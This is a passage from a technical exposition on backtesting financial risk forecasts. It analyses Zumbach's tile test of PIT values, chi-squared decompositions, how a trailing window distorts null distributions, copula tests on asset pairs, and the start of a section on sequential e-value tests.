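The size of R under the null hypothesis follows from the variance of a single count. If the PIT values are independent and uniform, each of the m values in an interval falls into a given band with probability 1/K. Let an indicator equal 1 if a value falls into the band and 0 otherwise. The square of the indicator is the indicator itself, so its variance is

1/K − (1/K)² = (1/K)(1 − 1/K).

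The tile count is the sum of m independent indicators, and therefore

Var(n_jk) = m(1/K)(1 − 1/K).

Every count has mean m/K, so this is also the average value of R² under the null hypothesis. With eight bands and intervals of 20 trading days, each tile should contain 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

The counts in one interval are dependent because they must add up to m. *The Properties of Some Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2002) gives the full covariance matrix for such counts. For equal bands, two counts in the same interval have covariance −m/K² and correlation −1/(K−1), which is −1/7 with eight bands. Counts in different intervals are independent.

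The variance formula also depends on having exactly one point per date. If the points were scattered at random in both directions, as in David and Zumbach's square, the variance would be (m/K)(1 − 1/(JK)). With eight bands and many intervals, this is about 14% larger, so using it for PIT values plotted against time would set the threshold too high.

PIT values from forecasts several steps ahead are not independent, and *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) shows that PIT values from a trailing window vary less than independent uniform draws. Zumbach therefore simulates the null distribution. The chi-squared calculations below assume independent one-step-ahead PIT values, which make the test easy to analyse by hand.

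### The link with Pearson's chi-squared test

For interval j, Pearson's statistic is

X_j² = Σ_k (n_jk − m/K)² / (m/K).

If all intervals have the same length, every tile has the same expected count, and adding up the J statistics gives

X² = X_1² + … + X_J² = (J·K²/m) · R².

The squared tile statistic is therefore proportional to a sum of ordinary chi-squared statistics, one per interval. For a given tiling, R increases whenever X² does, so both give the same p-value.

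Under the null hypothesis, each X_j² is approximately chi-squared with K−1 degrees of freedom. The intervals are independent, so the sum of the X_j² is approximately chi-squared with J(K−1) degrees of freedom.

If the intervals have clearly different lengths, the two statistics are no longer proportional. R² adds up raw squared deviations, so long intervals contribute more because their counts vary more. Pearson's statistic corrects for this by dividing each squared deviation by the interval's expected count.

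### Splitting the statistic into a pooled part and a part for differences over time

A large value of X² can mean that the overall spread is uneven, that the spread changes over time, or both. Simple algebra separates the two. Let n̄_k be the average count in band k over the J intervals. For each tile,

n_jk − m/K = (n_jk − n̄_k) + (n̄_k − m/K).

Square both sides and add up over the intervals. The cross term is 2(n̄_k − m/K) times the sum of n_jk − n̄_k, and that sum is zero because deviations from an average cancel. Dividing by m/K and adding up over the bands leaves

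X² = Σ_k J(n̄_k − m/K)²/(m/K) + Σ_j Σ_k (n_jk − n̄_k)²/(m/K).

Since J·n̄_k is the total count in band k, the first sum is Pearson's statistic for the histogram of the whole sample, with K−1 degrees of freedom. The second sum has (J−1)(K−1) degrees of freedom and is zero if every interval has the same histogram, whatever its shape. Under the null hypothesis the two sums are approximately independent, so a tester can examine each separately.

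This corresponds, for counts, to splitting the Kullback–Leibler divergence into a part that the pooled histogram shows and a part that it does not. In large samples with mild miscalibration, X² is close to 2T times the average divergence computed from the band probabilities.

A table of intervals by bands is a contingency table, the usual format for testing whether two classifications are related. Wallis (2001) had already recast tests of interval and density forecasts as Pearson tests on such tables and applied the tests to inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Bank of England.

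The usual contingency-table test differs slightly from the second sum because it estimates the expected counts from the pooled data instead of using m/K. The difference appears in an example from an online textbook, LibreTexts' *Repeated G–Tests of Goodness-of-Fit*. When 2,078 people from six ethnic groups in Israel folded their arms, 925 put the right arm on top. The null hypothesis was an even split in every group. The six separate Pearson statistics add up to 31.68. With the null expectation in every denominator, the pooled part is 25.02 and the part for differences between groups is 6.67, which add up to the total apart from rounding. The standard contingency-table test gives 6.75 for the differences, so the two parts add up to 31.77, slightly more than the total.

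Pearson's chi-squared values add, even for groups of unequal size, if the tester keeps the null expectation throughout. LibreTexts concludes instead that they do not add, and recommends the G-test, the likelihood-ratio version of the test. G-test values do add exactly with estimated expectations.

### The two-regime example

Take 1,000 forecasts by the forecaster who ignores the regime and always issues the same mixture, with 500 calm days followed by 500 volatile ones. Use two intervals that match the regimes and four bands. Each tile should then contain 125 points. The quartiles of the mixture lie at −0.92, 0 and 0.92, and the average counts are:

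| PIT band | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 days (calm) | 89 | 161 | 161 | 89 |
| Last 500 days (volatile) | 161 | 89 | 89 | 161 |
| Whole sample | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Each tile's count differs from its expected count by 36 points, so R = 36. Under the null hypothesis, R should be about √(500 · ¼ · ¾) = 9.7.

Each tile contributes 36²/125 ≈ 10.4 to the chi-squared statistic, so the eight tiles total about 83, which is above the 5% critical value of 12.6 for 2 × 3 = 6 degrees of freedom. The pooled part is 0 because each band contains exactly 250 points, so all of the 83 comes from differences between the two halves. In a real sample, random scatter around these average counts would add about 6 to the statistic.

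This result depends on where the cuts fall. If the same 500 calm days came in the middle of the sample, with 250 volatile days on each side, each half would contain 250 calm and 250 volatile days. Every tile would then have an average count of 125, and the test with two intervals would reject no more often than it should. If a share f of an interval's days are calm, its deviations are 2f − 1 times those of an entirely calm interval, and its contribution to X² is multiplied by (2f − 1)². An interval that is three quarters calm therefore contributes a quarter as much as one that is entirely calm. Four intervals of 250 days would restore the value of 83, since each would lie within one regime.

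### Choosing the bands

Zumbach tried several tilings, including some that refined the time axis and the PIT axis together, and settled on eight PIT bands with progressively shorter time intervals. The choice reflects the view that financial risk forecasts fail mostly in how they follow market changes, so the time axis is the one worth examining at many scales.

More bands show the shape of a fault in more detail. In the two-regime example, four bands capture only about 45% of the divergence between the true and the forecast distributions, because PIT values of 0.01 and 0.24 fall in the same band. Eight bands capture about 79%. The outermost band then contains 4.8% of calm days and 20.2% of volatile ones. With the same 1,000 forecasts and two intervals, the expected deviations contribute 138 to X² instead of 83. However, each extra band also adds J degrees of freedom.

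Textbook rules for the number of bands disagree. Mann and Wald's formula from 1942 recommends 28 equal classes for a sample of 150. A rule of thumb in NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, suggests about 15. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2004), in *Sensitivity of the Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Test to the Partitioning of Data*, simulated the power of the test directly and found that, against errors in spread, it was usually highest with between four and ten classes. For samples of 150 at the 5% level, their rejection rates were:

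| Number of equal classes | True standard deviation 0.8 times the forecast's | True standard deviation 1.2 times the forecast's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.5% | 27.7% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 38.7% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 40.5% |

Of the three bin counts, eight is the best when forecasts are too wide and nearly the best when they are too narrow. The simulations use a single histogram, but the tile test sums the same statistic over intervals, so a similar trade-off should apply. The simulations therefore give some support to a choice that Zumbach made after exploratory work, without a formal argument.

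The same simulations suggest that unequal classes might work better. With eight classes, of which the two lowest and the two highest each held 7.5% of the probability, the rejection rate rose from 38.7% to 54.5% for forecasts that were too narrow and rose slightly for forecasts that were too wide. A tile test with unequal bands would need to divide each squared deviation by its own expected count, because R would otherwise give the widest bands the most influence.

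Rarely traded stocks need a different adjustment. On many days their price does not move, and these zero returns produce a spike of PIT values near 1/2 that has little to do with the quality of the risk forecast. Zumbach leaves out the tiles around 1/2, both in the data and in the simulated null distribution. With eight bands, dropping the two middle ones lowers the average contribution of each interval to X² from 7 to 5.25. The test then also misses any real fault in the centre of the distribution. David and Zumbach instead draw the PIT value at random within the jump that the repeated zeros cause, as in the randomised PIT for counts, which lets them keep every tile.

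### Choosing the intervals

Zumbach starts with the whole sample as one interval and multiplies the number of intervals by √2 at each step, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16 and so on after rounding. The sequence stops when the average tile would contain fewer than two points. With eight bands, each interval therefore needs at least 16 forecasts, or roughly a month of trading days. A simulated sample of 5,052 days, about 20 years, allows up to 256 intervals, with an average of 2.5 points per tile.

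Two points per tile is below the minimum of five that NIST lists among its rules of thumb. The minimum exists because the chi-squared approximation can be poor when counts are small. It matters less here because Zumbach simulates the null distribution instead of relying on the approximation, and because the approximation improves when many intervals are added up. For equal bands, X_j² has a mean of exactly K−1 and a variance of exactly 2(K−1)(1 − 1/m). With 16 forecasts per interval, the variance is only 6% lower than the approximation implies, and the sum over a few hundred such intervals is close to normal.

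Small steps between interval lengths help because periods of miscalibration don't generally line up with the tester's interval boundaries. Suppose calm and volatile regimes alternate every 500 days over 4,000 days. A search for a single break date can miss this pattern. The next table shows the average X² for eight bands alongside the 5% critical value.

| Interval length (days) | Number of intervals | Average X² | Critical value |
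|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14 | 24 |
| 1,333 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 27 | 41 |
| 667 | 6 | 133 | 58 |
| 500 | 8 | 608 | 74 |
| 250 | 16 | 663 | 138 |
| 31 | 128 | 1,431 | 967 |

The test misses the fault with intervals of 1,000 days because each contains one calm and one volatile regime. Although intervals of 1,333 days are longer, the test usually detects the fault with them because the first contains 833 calm days and 500 volatile ones, while the last contains 500 calm days and 833 volatile ones. A tester who only doubled the number of intervals would skip both this length and 667 days.

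### Reading the p-value against the interval length

Zumbach plots the p-value against the length of the intervals in years. At the right-hand end, the whole sample forms a single interval, and the tile test is Pearson's test on the overall histogram. Further left, the intervals are shorter and the test is more sensitive to changes in the spread of PIT values over time.

For the alternating regimes in the table, the p-value would look unremarkable at tile lengths of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 days, and practically zero at 500 days and below. This pattern indicates a fault that cancels out over long periods. The length at which the p-value collapses is only a rough guide to how long each phase of the fault lasts, since the p-value is also low at 1,333 days.

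A constant fault gives the opposite pattern. Suppose the forecast standard deviation is three quarters of the true one throughout a sample of 200. With the whole sample as one interval, X² averages about 28, twice the critical value of 14.1. With 12 intervals it averages about 104, just below the critical value of 106.4. When the fault is the same everywhere, cutting the sample adds degrees of freedom without adding evidence. P-values that are low at the right of the plot and rise towards the left therefore suggest that the shape or centre of the forecast distribution is wrong throughout the sample.

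The p-values at neighbouring lengths are hard to read separately, because they all use the same points. The doublings in the sequence can be disentangled exactly. If two neighbouring intervals have counts a and b in some band, and their union has an expected count of c, then

(a − c/2)²/(c/2) + (b − c/2)²/(c/2) = (a + b − c)²/c + (a − b)²/c.

Halving the intervals therefore increases X² by exactly the amount that the differences between the halves contribute. In the example, going from four intervals to eight adds 580 with 28 more degrees of freedom, so the fault shows at a scale of 500 days. Going from eight to 16 adds 55 with 56 more degrees of freedom, which is no more than chance would produce. The p-value at 250 days is practically zero only because the statistic includes the evidence from the 500-day scale.

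Running the test at 16 or so interval lengths makes a false rejection more likely. Zumbach uses the curve as a diagnostic and does not correct for this. A tester who wants a single overall result can fix one length in advance, apply a Bonferroni correction, or simulate the distribution of the smallest p-value along the whole curve.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the forecasts are calibrated, so it cannot be the probability that they are. For example, a p-value of 0.8 at every length does not mean that a method is 80% likely to be correct. Zumbach is therefore wrong to describe the p-value as essentially the probability that a risk method is correct.

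The same problem affects Zumbach's summary for a group of markets, which is the simple average of their p-values. For calibrated forecasts of ten independent markets, this average would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09. An average of 0.3 would then be fairly strong evidence against the method, although a single p-value of 0.3 is not evidence against it. Stock indexes move together, which makes the average more variable and this comparison too strict. Doubling the average is safe for dependent series, because the result is a valid, if cautious, p-value.

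### Finding out what is wrong after a rejection

Like the chi-squared test on a single histogram, the tile test gives the same result wherever the deviations occur and whichever way they go. In the example with two intervals and four bands, X² would also be 83 for each of these patterns:

| Counts in the first 500 days | Counts in the last 500 days | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 89, 161, 161, 89 | 161, 89, 89, 161 | too wide, then too narrow |
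| 89, 89, 161, 161 | 161, 161, 89, 89 | too low, then too high |
| 161, 89, 89, 161 | 161, 89, 89, 161 | too narrow throughout |

Zumbach acknowledges that the test does not identify what is wrong with a forecast and recommends other checks, such as lagged correlations and the overall distributions of returns and PIT values. But the tile counts contain much of this information. The split into a pooled part and a part for differences distinguishes the last pattern from the other two, because its pooled part is 83 instead of 0.

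To distinguish the first two patterns, a tester can split each interval's statistic by the shape of the deviation. Boero and colleagues' 2002 paper derives such a split from earlier work by Anderson. With four equal bands, it consists of three signed sums of the counts in the interval:

- location: the two upper bands minus the two lower ones;
- scale: the two outer bands minus the two middle ones;
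- skewness: the first and third bands minus the second and fourth.

Squaring each sum and dividing by m gives three values that add up exactly to X_j². Under the null hypothesis they are approximately independent, each with 1 degree of freedom. In the calm half of the two-regime example, the scale sum is 178 − 322 = −144, and 144²/500 = 41.5, which is that interval's entire statistic. In the volatile half, the scale sum is +144. The signs show that the forecasts were first too wide and then too narrow.

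The next table shows the sum of each component over two 500-day intervals for the two-regime forecaster and for the earlier example of a bias that changes sign.

| Fault | Location | Scale | Skewness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored regime | 0 | 83.2 | 0 | 83.2 |
| Bias that changes sign | 146.6 | 0.1 | 42.7 | 189.4 |

The component names are only approximate. The biased forecasts have the wrong centre and hardly any error in skewness, but the shift also affects the skewness sum by moving points between the bands it compares. Using eight bands adds a kurtosis component, which compares the extremes and the centre with the bands in between, and three more components that have no simple interpretation. In the two-regime example, one of these three accounts for about a quarter of the eight-band statistic.

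Unequal bands make this split harder to use because the components are no longer independent. Boero and colleagues prove this, contrary to Anderson's claim, though they also prove that each component still has the right distribution on its own. They found that the skewness component is weak even with equal bands. It detected a moderately skewed distribution in 12% of samples of 100, while a standard test based on the sample skewness detected it in 49%.

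The tester can also look at individual tiles. In the two-regime example, each tile's count is 36/9.7 = 3.7 standard deviations from its expected value, well beyond the Bonferroni threshold of 2.7 for eight tiles. These checks are of little use in fine tilings. With 256 intervals of 20 days and eight bands there are 2,048 tiles, and after a Bonferroni correction a tile would have to contain at least 11 of its interval's 20 points to count as a surplus.

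David and Zumbach examined the tile deviations after their test had rejected some pairs of assets. Most of the plots showed large deviations in scattered tiles, with no recognisable structure. The exception was the pair of Swiss franc and euro exchange rates against the dollar, whose deviations formed a rough line across the square. The Swiss central bank's cap on the franc against the euro from 2011 to 2015 may have contributed, but it could not explain the deviations alone, because similar ones appeared in data from 1990 to 2001, when the franc floated freely.

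## The null distribution of the tile statistic and the results it gives

Zumbach applied the tile test to daily returns of ten major stock indexes, computing p-values against independent uniform draws. The forecasting method that had given evenly scattered PIT values for UBS had p-values close to 1 for all ten indexes at interval lengths above about two years. Random numbers would almost never fill the tiles so evenly. An ideal forecast should give p-values scattered between 0 and 1, with an average of about 1/2. Stock indexes move together, so the ten high p-values are not independent evidence, but other data sets gave the same result. Zumbach found no error in the software, and a plot of the PIT values looked like ordinary random dots.

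### Why a trailing window evens out PIT values

This happens because of how the method builds its forecast distributions. An innovation is a day's return divided by the volatility forecast for that day. The method, which Zumbach calls historical innovations, multiplies each of the last 500 innovations by the current volatility forecast and gives the 500 results equal probability. Each innovation is therefore an outcome on one day and part of the forecast distributions for the next 500 days.

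Suppose that, by chance, five more innovations than expected fall in the highest of the eight PIT bands within a month. Once these innovations are in the window, the top eighth of the forecast distribution starts at a higher value, and the true probability of an outcome above that value drops by about 5/500, or one percentage point. Over the next 500 days, the band should receive about five fewer PIT values than it otherwise would, which cancels the earlier surplus. Similarly, a run of innovations close to zero makes the centre of the forecast distribution narrower, which pushes later PIT values outwards.

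The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the innovations are independent and always have the same distribution. Let d_t be 1 − 1/K if the innovation on day t falls in the true band k and −1/K if it does not, and let W be the window length. The deviation of the PIT count on day t is then approximately

d_t − (d_{t−1} + … + d_{t−W})/W.

When these deviations are added up over an interval, an innovation contributes d once on its own day and −d/W on each of the next W days. If all of those days lie in the interval, the contributions add up to zero. Only innovations from the last W days of the interval and the W days before it are left. For intervals of m days with m ≥ W, the variance of a tile count is therefore about

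(2W/3)(1/K)(1 − 1/K),

instead of m(1/K)(1 − 1/K). It stops growing with the length of the interval. For shorter intervals, the usual variance is multiplied by 1 − (m/W)²/3.

The table shows the root mean square value of the tile statistic R for calibrated forecasts, calculated from these formulas for a 500-day window, eight bands and a sample of 5,052 days.

| Number of intervals | Days per interval | R with independent PIT values | R with a trailing window |
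|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 79 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 316 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 632 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1,263 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5,052 | 23.5 | 6.0 |

The effect is practically invisible in a correlogram. The correlation between PIT values k days apart is about −k/W² for k up to W, so with a 500-day window its magnitude is at most about 0.002, while the 95% limits for 5,052 forecasts are ±0.028. But these small correlations are all negative, and over 500 lags they add up to about −1/2, enough to cancel nearly all the variance of a count over a long interval.

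A test of the overall rate of VaR exceedances is affected too. Over 2,500 days, the number of returns below a calibrated forecast's 5% quantile has a standard deviation of 10.9 if exceedances are independent, but only about 4.0 with a 500-day trailing window. The usual test rejects when the count differs from its expected value by more than about 21, so with that window it would almost never reject. Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in backtesting historical simulation VaR models*, proved that this test is inconsistent for historical simulation and its volatility-adjusted version, meaning that even unlimited data would not make it certain to detect a faulty forecast. Its power can be below the significance level.

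### Running the forecasting recipe on simulated markets

Zumbach replaces the independent uniform draws with PIT values from a simulated market in which the forecasting recipe works as intended. For a forecast horizon of h days, the simulation has five steps:

1. Draw independent standard normal daily returns.
2. Add up every run of h successive returns and divide by √h, which gives overlapping h-day returns with variance 1.
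3. Convert these returns to PIT values using the same kind of distribution as the forecasting method.
4. Compute the tile statistic for every interval length.
5. Repeat 500 times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one.

Step 3 has three versions, which Zumbach calls benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Distribution used for the PIT values | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
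| 1 | the standard normal distribution | methods with a fixed shape, such as the normal or Student's t |
| 2 | the last 500 daily returns | methods with a trailing window of daily returns or innovations |
| 3 | the last 500 returns over h days | methods with a trailing window of returns or innovations at the forecast horizon |

At a horizon of one day, benchmark 1 produces independent uniform PIT values, and benchmarks 2 and 3 are identical. Volatility is constant in the simulated market, so the same benchmark works for both returns and innovations. A method that fits a curve to a trailing window would need its own benchmark, because the fitted curve also depends on earlier outcomes.

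Zumbach compared the null distributions for 5,052 days divided into four intervals of about five years. The distributions under benchmarks 1 and 2 hardly overlapped. The variance formula gives a similar result. About 95% of samples with independent PIT values should have R above 9.1, and about 95% of those with a trailing window should have R below 7.6. A method that uses a trailing window and has an R between these values would therefore look clearly faulty compared with other trailing-window samples, but exceptionally good compared with independent draws.

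With 500 simulations, the p-values are somewhat coarse. The estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 has a simulation error of about 0.01, and the smallest possible positive p-value is 0.002.

The choice of normal returns does not matter at the one-day horizon. A PIT value from a trailing window depends only on the outcome's rank among the values in the window. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that ranks have the same distribution whatever distribution the values come from, if the values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent returns with heavy tails would therefore give the same null distribution. At longer horizons the result does not apply exactly, because overlapping returns are not exchangeable.

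### Overlapping horizons and tied values

Ten-day returns on successive dates share nine of their ten daily returns. Keeping only every tenth forecast would remove the overlap, but also 90% of the sample. Zumbach keeps them all and reproduces the dependence in the simulation. The average tile statistic grows with the horizon h roughly as h^0.25 to h^0.3, so at ten days it is 1.8 to 2.0 times its one-day value. With only every tenth forecast, the counts would be 3.2 times as noisy, relative to their expected size, as the one-day counts. The full sample is therefore as informative as 2.5 to 3.2 times the number of forecasts left after thinning.

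Tests that estimate the dependence from the data, such as the one in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018), need only the covariances at lags shorter than the forecast horizon. Such a test would not correct for a trailing window, because at a ten-day horizon it would use nine lags, while the window's effect is spread thinly over about 500.

Tied values, such as the zero returns of rarely traded stocks, make the distribution of the ranks depend on how often each value occurs, so one simulated null distribution cannot serve for every stock. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* shows that breaking ties at random, as David and Zumbach do, gives the ranks the same distribution for any exchangeable data. Dropping the tiles around 1/2 works only if the distortion stays inside them. The smallest possible price change also produces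 spikes in the returns of low-priced stocks, and these may lie further out.

### Estimated parameters

A trailing window is one case of a wider problem, which is that forecasters estimate their distributions from limited data. Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, worked out how estimation changes the variance of the number of VaR exceedances. The change depends on the model and on which past data the forecaster uses. If the forecast distribution consists simply of W past outcomes, their formulas give the following variances for a count over m days, relative to independent draws:

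| Data behind each forecast | Relative variance | With W = 500 and m = 1,263 |
|---|---|---|
| The same W outcomes throughout | 1 + m/W | 3.5 |
| The latest W outcomes (m ≥ W) | 2W/(3m) | 0.26 |
| All outcomes so far, starting with W | 1 | 1 |

A single reference sample has the opposite effect to a trailing window. If it contains too few large outcomes, every later forecast has the same fault, and the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Lis simulated this with a reference sample of 252 outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic behaved like the two-sample version, which has a wider null distribution. If the number of forecasts equals the size of the reference sample, a test using the usual 5% threshold would reject about 32% of the time, even though the outcomes and the reference sample come from the same distribution. With a trailing window of the same length, the rate would be about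 0.8%.

Lis also compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics from trailing-window PIT values with those from the exact PIT values of the same outcomes. The two were clearly correlated when there were few forecasts relative to the window length, but practically unrelated when the number of forecasts was similar to the window length. If each forecast has its own independent reference sample, as in an ensemble weather forecast, the errors average out and the usual test remains adequate. Lis notes that these results matter in practice because the European Central Bank recommends PIT-based checks of banks' internal risk models.

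Estimated models such as GARCH need a correction that depends on the model. Barendse, Kole and van Dijk derived one in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error* (2019) for joint tests of VaR and expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR. Their formula has separate terms for estimation error and for overlapping horizons. In simulations, uncorrected tests at the 5% level rejected correct models up to 36% of the time, and corrected tests at most 15%. The correction lowered power by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. In tests of FTSE 100 forecasts, it often raised p-values from below 0.05 or 0.10 to well above those levels, especially for the calmer period from 2009 to 2019.

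Zumbach's simulations account for estimation error only in the shape of the distribution. The long-memory volatility model has fixed parameters, so it needs no re-estimation. Any error in its volatility forecasts counts as a fault of the method.

### The results for stock indexes and exchange rates

The main data are ten stock indexes from January 1993 to April 2020 (6,614 days) and six exchange rates against the dollar from January 1990 to May 2020 (7,654 days). Zumbach compared five basic methods:

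| Method | Volatility forecast | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Historical returns | none | last 500 returns |
| RiskMetrics 1994 | average of past squared returns, with exponentially declining weights | normal |
| Long memory, normal | the same kind of average, with weights that decline more slowly | normal |
| Long memory, Student | as in the row above | Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom |
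| Historical innovations | as in the row above | last 500 innovations |

At the one-day horizon, historical returns did worst. Even against independent draws, the test rejected the method at almost every interval length. The only exceptions were some indexes at lengths above about five years. Against the benchmark for trailing windows, the test strongly rejected the method for all ten indexes at every length, including the whole sample.

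Over the whole sample of 6,614 days, the share of PIT values in one of eight bands should be 12.5%. The standard deviation of that share is 0.41 percentage points if the PIT values are independent, but only 0.09 with a 500-day trailing window. A share of 13% would therefore be unremarkable under independence but more than five standard deviations too high with the trailing window.

RiskMetrics 1994 and the long-memory model with Student's t distribution performed about equally, and neither did very well. Zumbach attributes this to the fixed shape, which cannot adapt to individual markets. In particular, both distributions are centred on zero, although stock indexes tend to rise. The zero centre is probably only part of the explanation. If an index gains 7% a year with an annual volatility of 18%, its average daily return is about 0.025 standard deviations. With the whole sample as one interval,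 the tile test would detect an error of that size in less than a quarter of samples. The shape is also wrong, as David and Zumbach later found that, in two major indexes, large falls were close to a Student's t distribution but large rises were less extreme.

Historical innovations gave the best results. Against their own benchmark, the test did not reject them for most series, although the p-values could have been better. Zumbach also found that the choice of volatility model mattered less for this method. The method divides past returns by past volatility forecasts and multiplies them by today's forecast, so a model that always overstates volatility by 20% would still give the correct forecast, but one that reacts too slowly to a crisis would not, because its errors change over time.

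At the ten-day horizon, the methods based on trailing windows have two versions. One scales daily returns or innovations by √10, and the other uses ten-day returns or innovations directly. The daily version has more independent data, while the ten-day version can pick up patterns that build up over several days. The ten-day version worked better, especially for the indexes. The methods ranked the same as at one day, although the test was less powerful. Results were consistent for commodity indexes, Swiss stocks and horizons of 2, 5 and 30 days.

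### How much the results prove

The evidence against historical returns is strong at intervals of a few months, which are the ones that matter for managing risk. The trailing window hardly changes the null distribution at these lengths, so the rejection does not depend on the choice of benchmark. The rejection is also unsurprising, because volatility clusters.

Zumbach instead takes the rejection over the whole sample as a sign that more than 25 years is too short for the distribution of returns to reach its long-run form. But a longer sample may not help. In the earlier example, with a 500-day window and regimes that alternate every 500 days, returns fall below the forecast's 5% quantile about 6% of the time, however long the sample.

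The advantage of historical innovations is harder to measure. Zumbach compares all the methods against benchmark 1, and then each against its own benchmark. At intervals longer than about a year, benchmark 1 favours methods with trailing windows, so part of their lead there comes from the paradox. Separate benchmarks remove this advantage, but they make the p-values hard to compare, so a method with a p-value of 0.4 is not necessarily better than one with 0.2. Comparing the methods against benchmark 1 at intervals of up to six months avoids most of both problems.

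The simulated market has constant volatility and no heavy tails, and Zumbach calls it a tough standard because real markets are much harder to forecast. For historical innovations at one day, however, it gives exactly the right null distribution. If the volatility forecasts are correct, the innovations are independent and have a fixed distribution, however much volatility itself changes. At ten days it gives only an approximation, because volatility can change within the ten days and affect how strongly overlapping returns depend on one another.

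Passing the test against an adapted benchmark also shows only that the method did about as well as its recipe would if its assumptions held, not that it is completely calibrated. A window of 500 innovations still estimates the extreme tails poorly, and the benchmark contains the same estimation error.

The probability that a method is right depends partly on how plausible the method was beforehand and on the test's power, so neither a single p-value nor Zumbach's average across series gives that probability. Suppose half of all candidate methods are correct and the test uses the 5% level. If the test detects 60% of the faulty methods, a method that passes has a 70% chance of being correct. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 54%.

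The average is not a valid p-value either. Suppose two series have p-values that add up to exactly 0.10 whenever either is below 0.10, and are equal otherwise. Each p-value can still be uniform, as it should be for calibrated forecasts, but their average is 0.05 in 10% of samples. Doubling the average fixes this, and *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows that no smaller factor is enough in general. At the 5% level, the average must then be 0.025 or less, which one high p-value can prevent. If nine indexes have p-values of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.6, the doubled average is 0.12, whereas the Bonferroni correction gives 0.01.

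Zumbach designed both the test and the method that did best. Zumbach's *Backtesting risk methodologies from one day to one year* (2007) had already introduced a long-memory method and reported that it outperformed the existing ones on 233 series at every horizon. In the later comparison, Zumbach set the degrees of freedom of Student's t distribution to 6 instead of the original 5 because this gave slightly better results, a choice that may favour that model. Lis's simulations support the explanation of the paradox but do not compare forecasting methods.

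### Testing pairs of assets

A portfolio's risk also depends on how its assets move together. David and Zumbach tested models of this joint behaviour for 21 indexes and six exchange rates, using 5,311 to 5,900 days of data for each pair. Each model was a copula, which is the joint distribution of two assets' PIT values. If the copula is right, Rosenblatt's transform turns each pair of PIT values into two independent uniform numbers. The first is one asset's PIT value, and the second is the conditional probability, given the first, that the other asset's PIT value would be no larger than it was. The 27 assets form 351 pairs, and either asset in a pair can come first, which gives 702 tests.

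They first fitted a Student copula, which allows joint extreme movements, to each pair's whole sample. The tile test rejected it in 21 of the 702 cases, or 3.0%. This is weaker support for the Student copula than it appears, because the test should reject a correct copula only about 1% of the time, rather than the 5% expected by chance. The first coordinate of each point came from the ranks within the sample, so each of the ten columns of tiles contained almost exactly a tenth of the points. The null distribution came from unrestricted random points, whose column counts vary. Fitting the copula to the same data lowers the expected rejection rate further.

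They then tested one-day forecasts built from the last 500 pairs of innovations. To estimate the conditional probability for the second asset, they gave more weight to past days on which the first asset had a similar PIT value, so only about 30 of the 500 days counted. The paradox appeared again. In simulations with 5,811 points, the 5% threshold for the tile statistic was about 6.5, compared with about 8.5 for independent random points.

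The lower threshold is more likely to come from the trailing window than from the regular spacing of the conditional probabilities, which is David and Zumbach's explanation. With a trailing window, each outcome again becomes part of later forecasts. The conditional probabilities are roughly multiples of 1/30, but independent draws from 30 evenly spaced values fall into ten bands just as irregularly as draws from a continuous range, so spacing alone would not lower the threshold.

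With the simulated null distribution, the test rejected 87 of the 702 forecasts, or 12%. David and Zumbach call this too high but still acceptable. The 702 results are far from independent, since each asset appears in 52 of them, so the excess over 5% is hard to judge. Many of the rejections were for highly correlated pairs of stock indexes. Some of these may be false, because the null distribution was simulated with a correlation of 0.4, and David and Zumbach report that this makes p-values too small for such pairs.

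They could test only pairs, and only at a one-day horizon. With three assets, too few of the 500 past days would resemble the current one in both of the first two assets. They estimate that going further would require samples at least ten times as long. Some insurers and pension funds must forecast a loss that they should exceed in only 1% of years, and collecting 30 exceedances to test such a forecast would take about 3,000 years.

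## Sequential tests that follow the evidence through time

The tests described so far assume that the tester chose the sample before looking at the PIT values. But many forecasters check their forecasts as each outcome arrives, and look harder when something seems wrong. Sequential tests let the tester check the PIT values after every outcome and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate.

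### Why repeated looks spoil a p-value

Suppose the forecasts are ideal and a tester compares the average PIT value with 1/2 at the 5% level. With a sample size fixed in advance, the test rejects 5% of the time. If the tester instead looks after every 100 forecasts and stops at the first rejection, the probability of a false rejection is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. With a look after every daily forecast, this probability exceeds 40% within a year. It tends to 100% in the long run because the distance between the average PIT value and 1/2, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

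Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year, which would be true if each check used new data. Checks on all the data so far overlap heavily, so the probability of a false alarm is lower, but it is still many times the nominal 5%. A Bonferroni correction does not solve the problem, because it requires fixing the number of checks in advance.

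### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative quantity E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, E reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the null, so 1/E can serve as a p-value.

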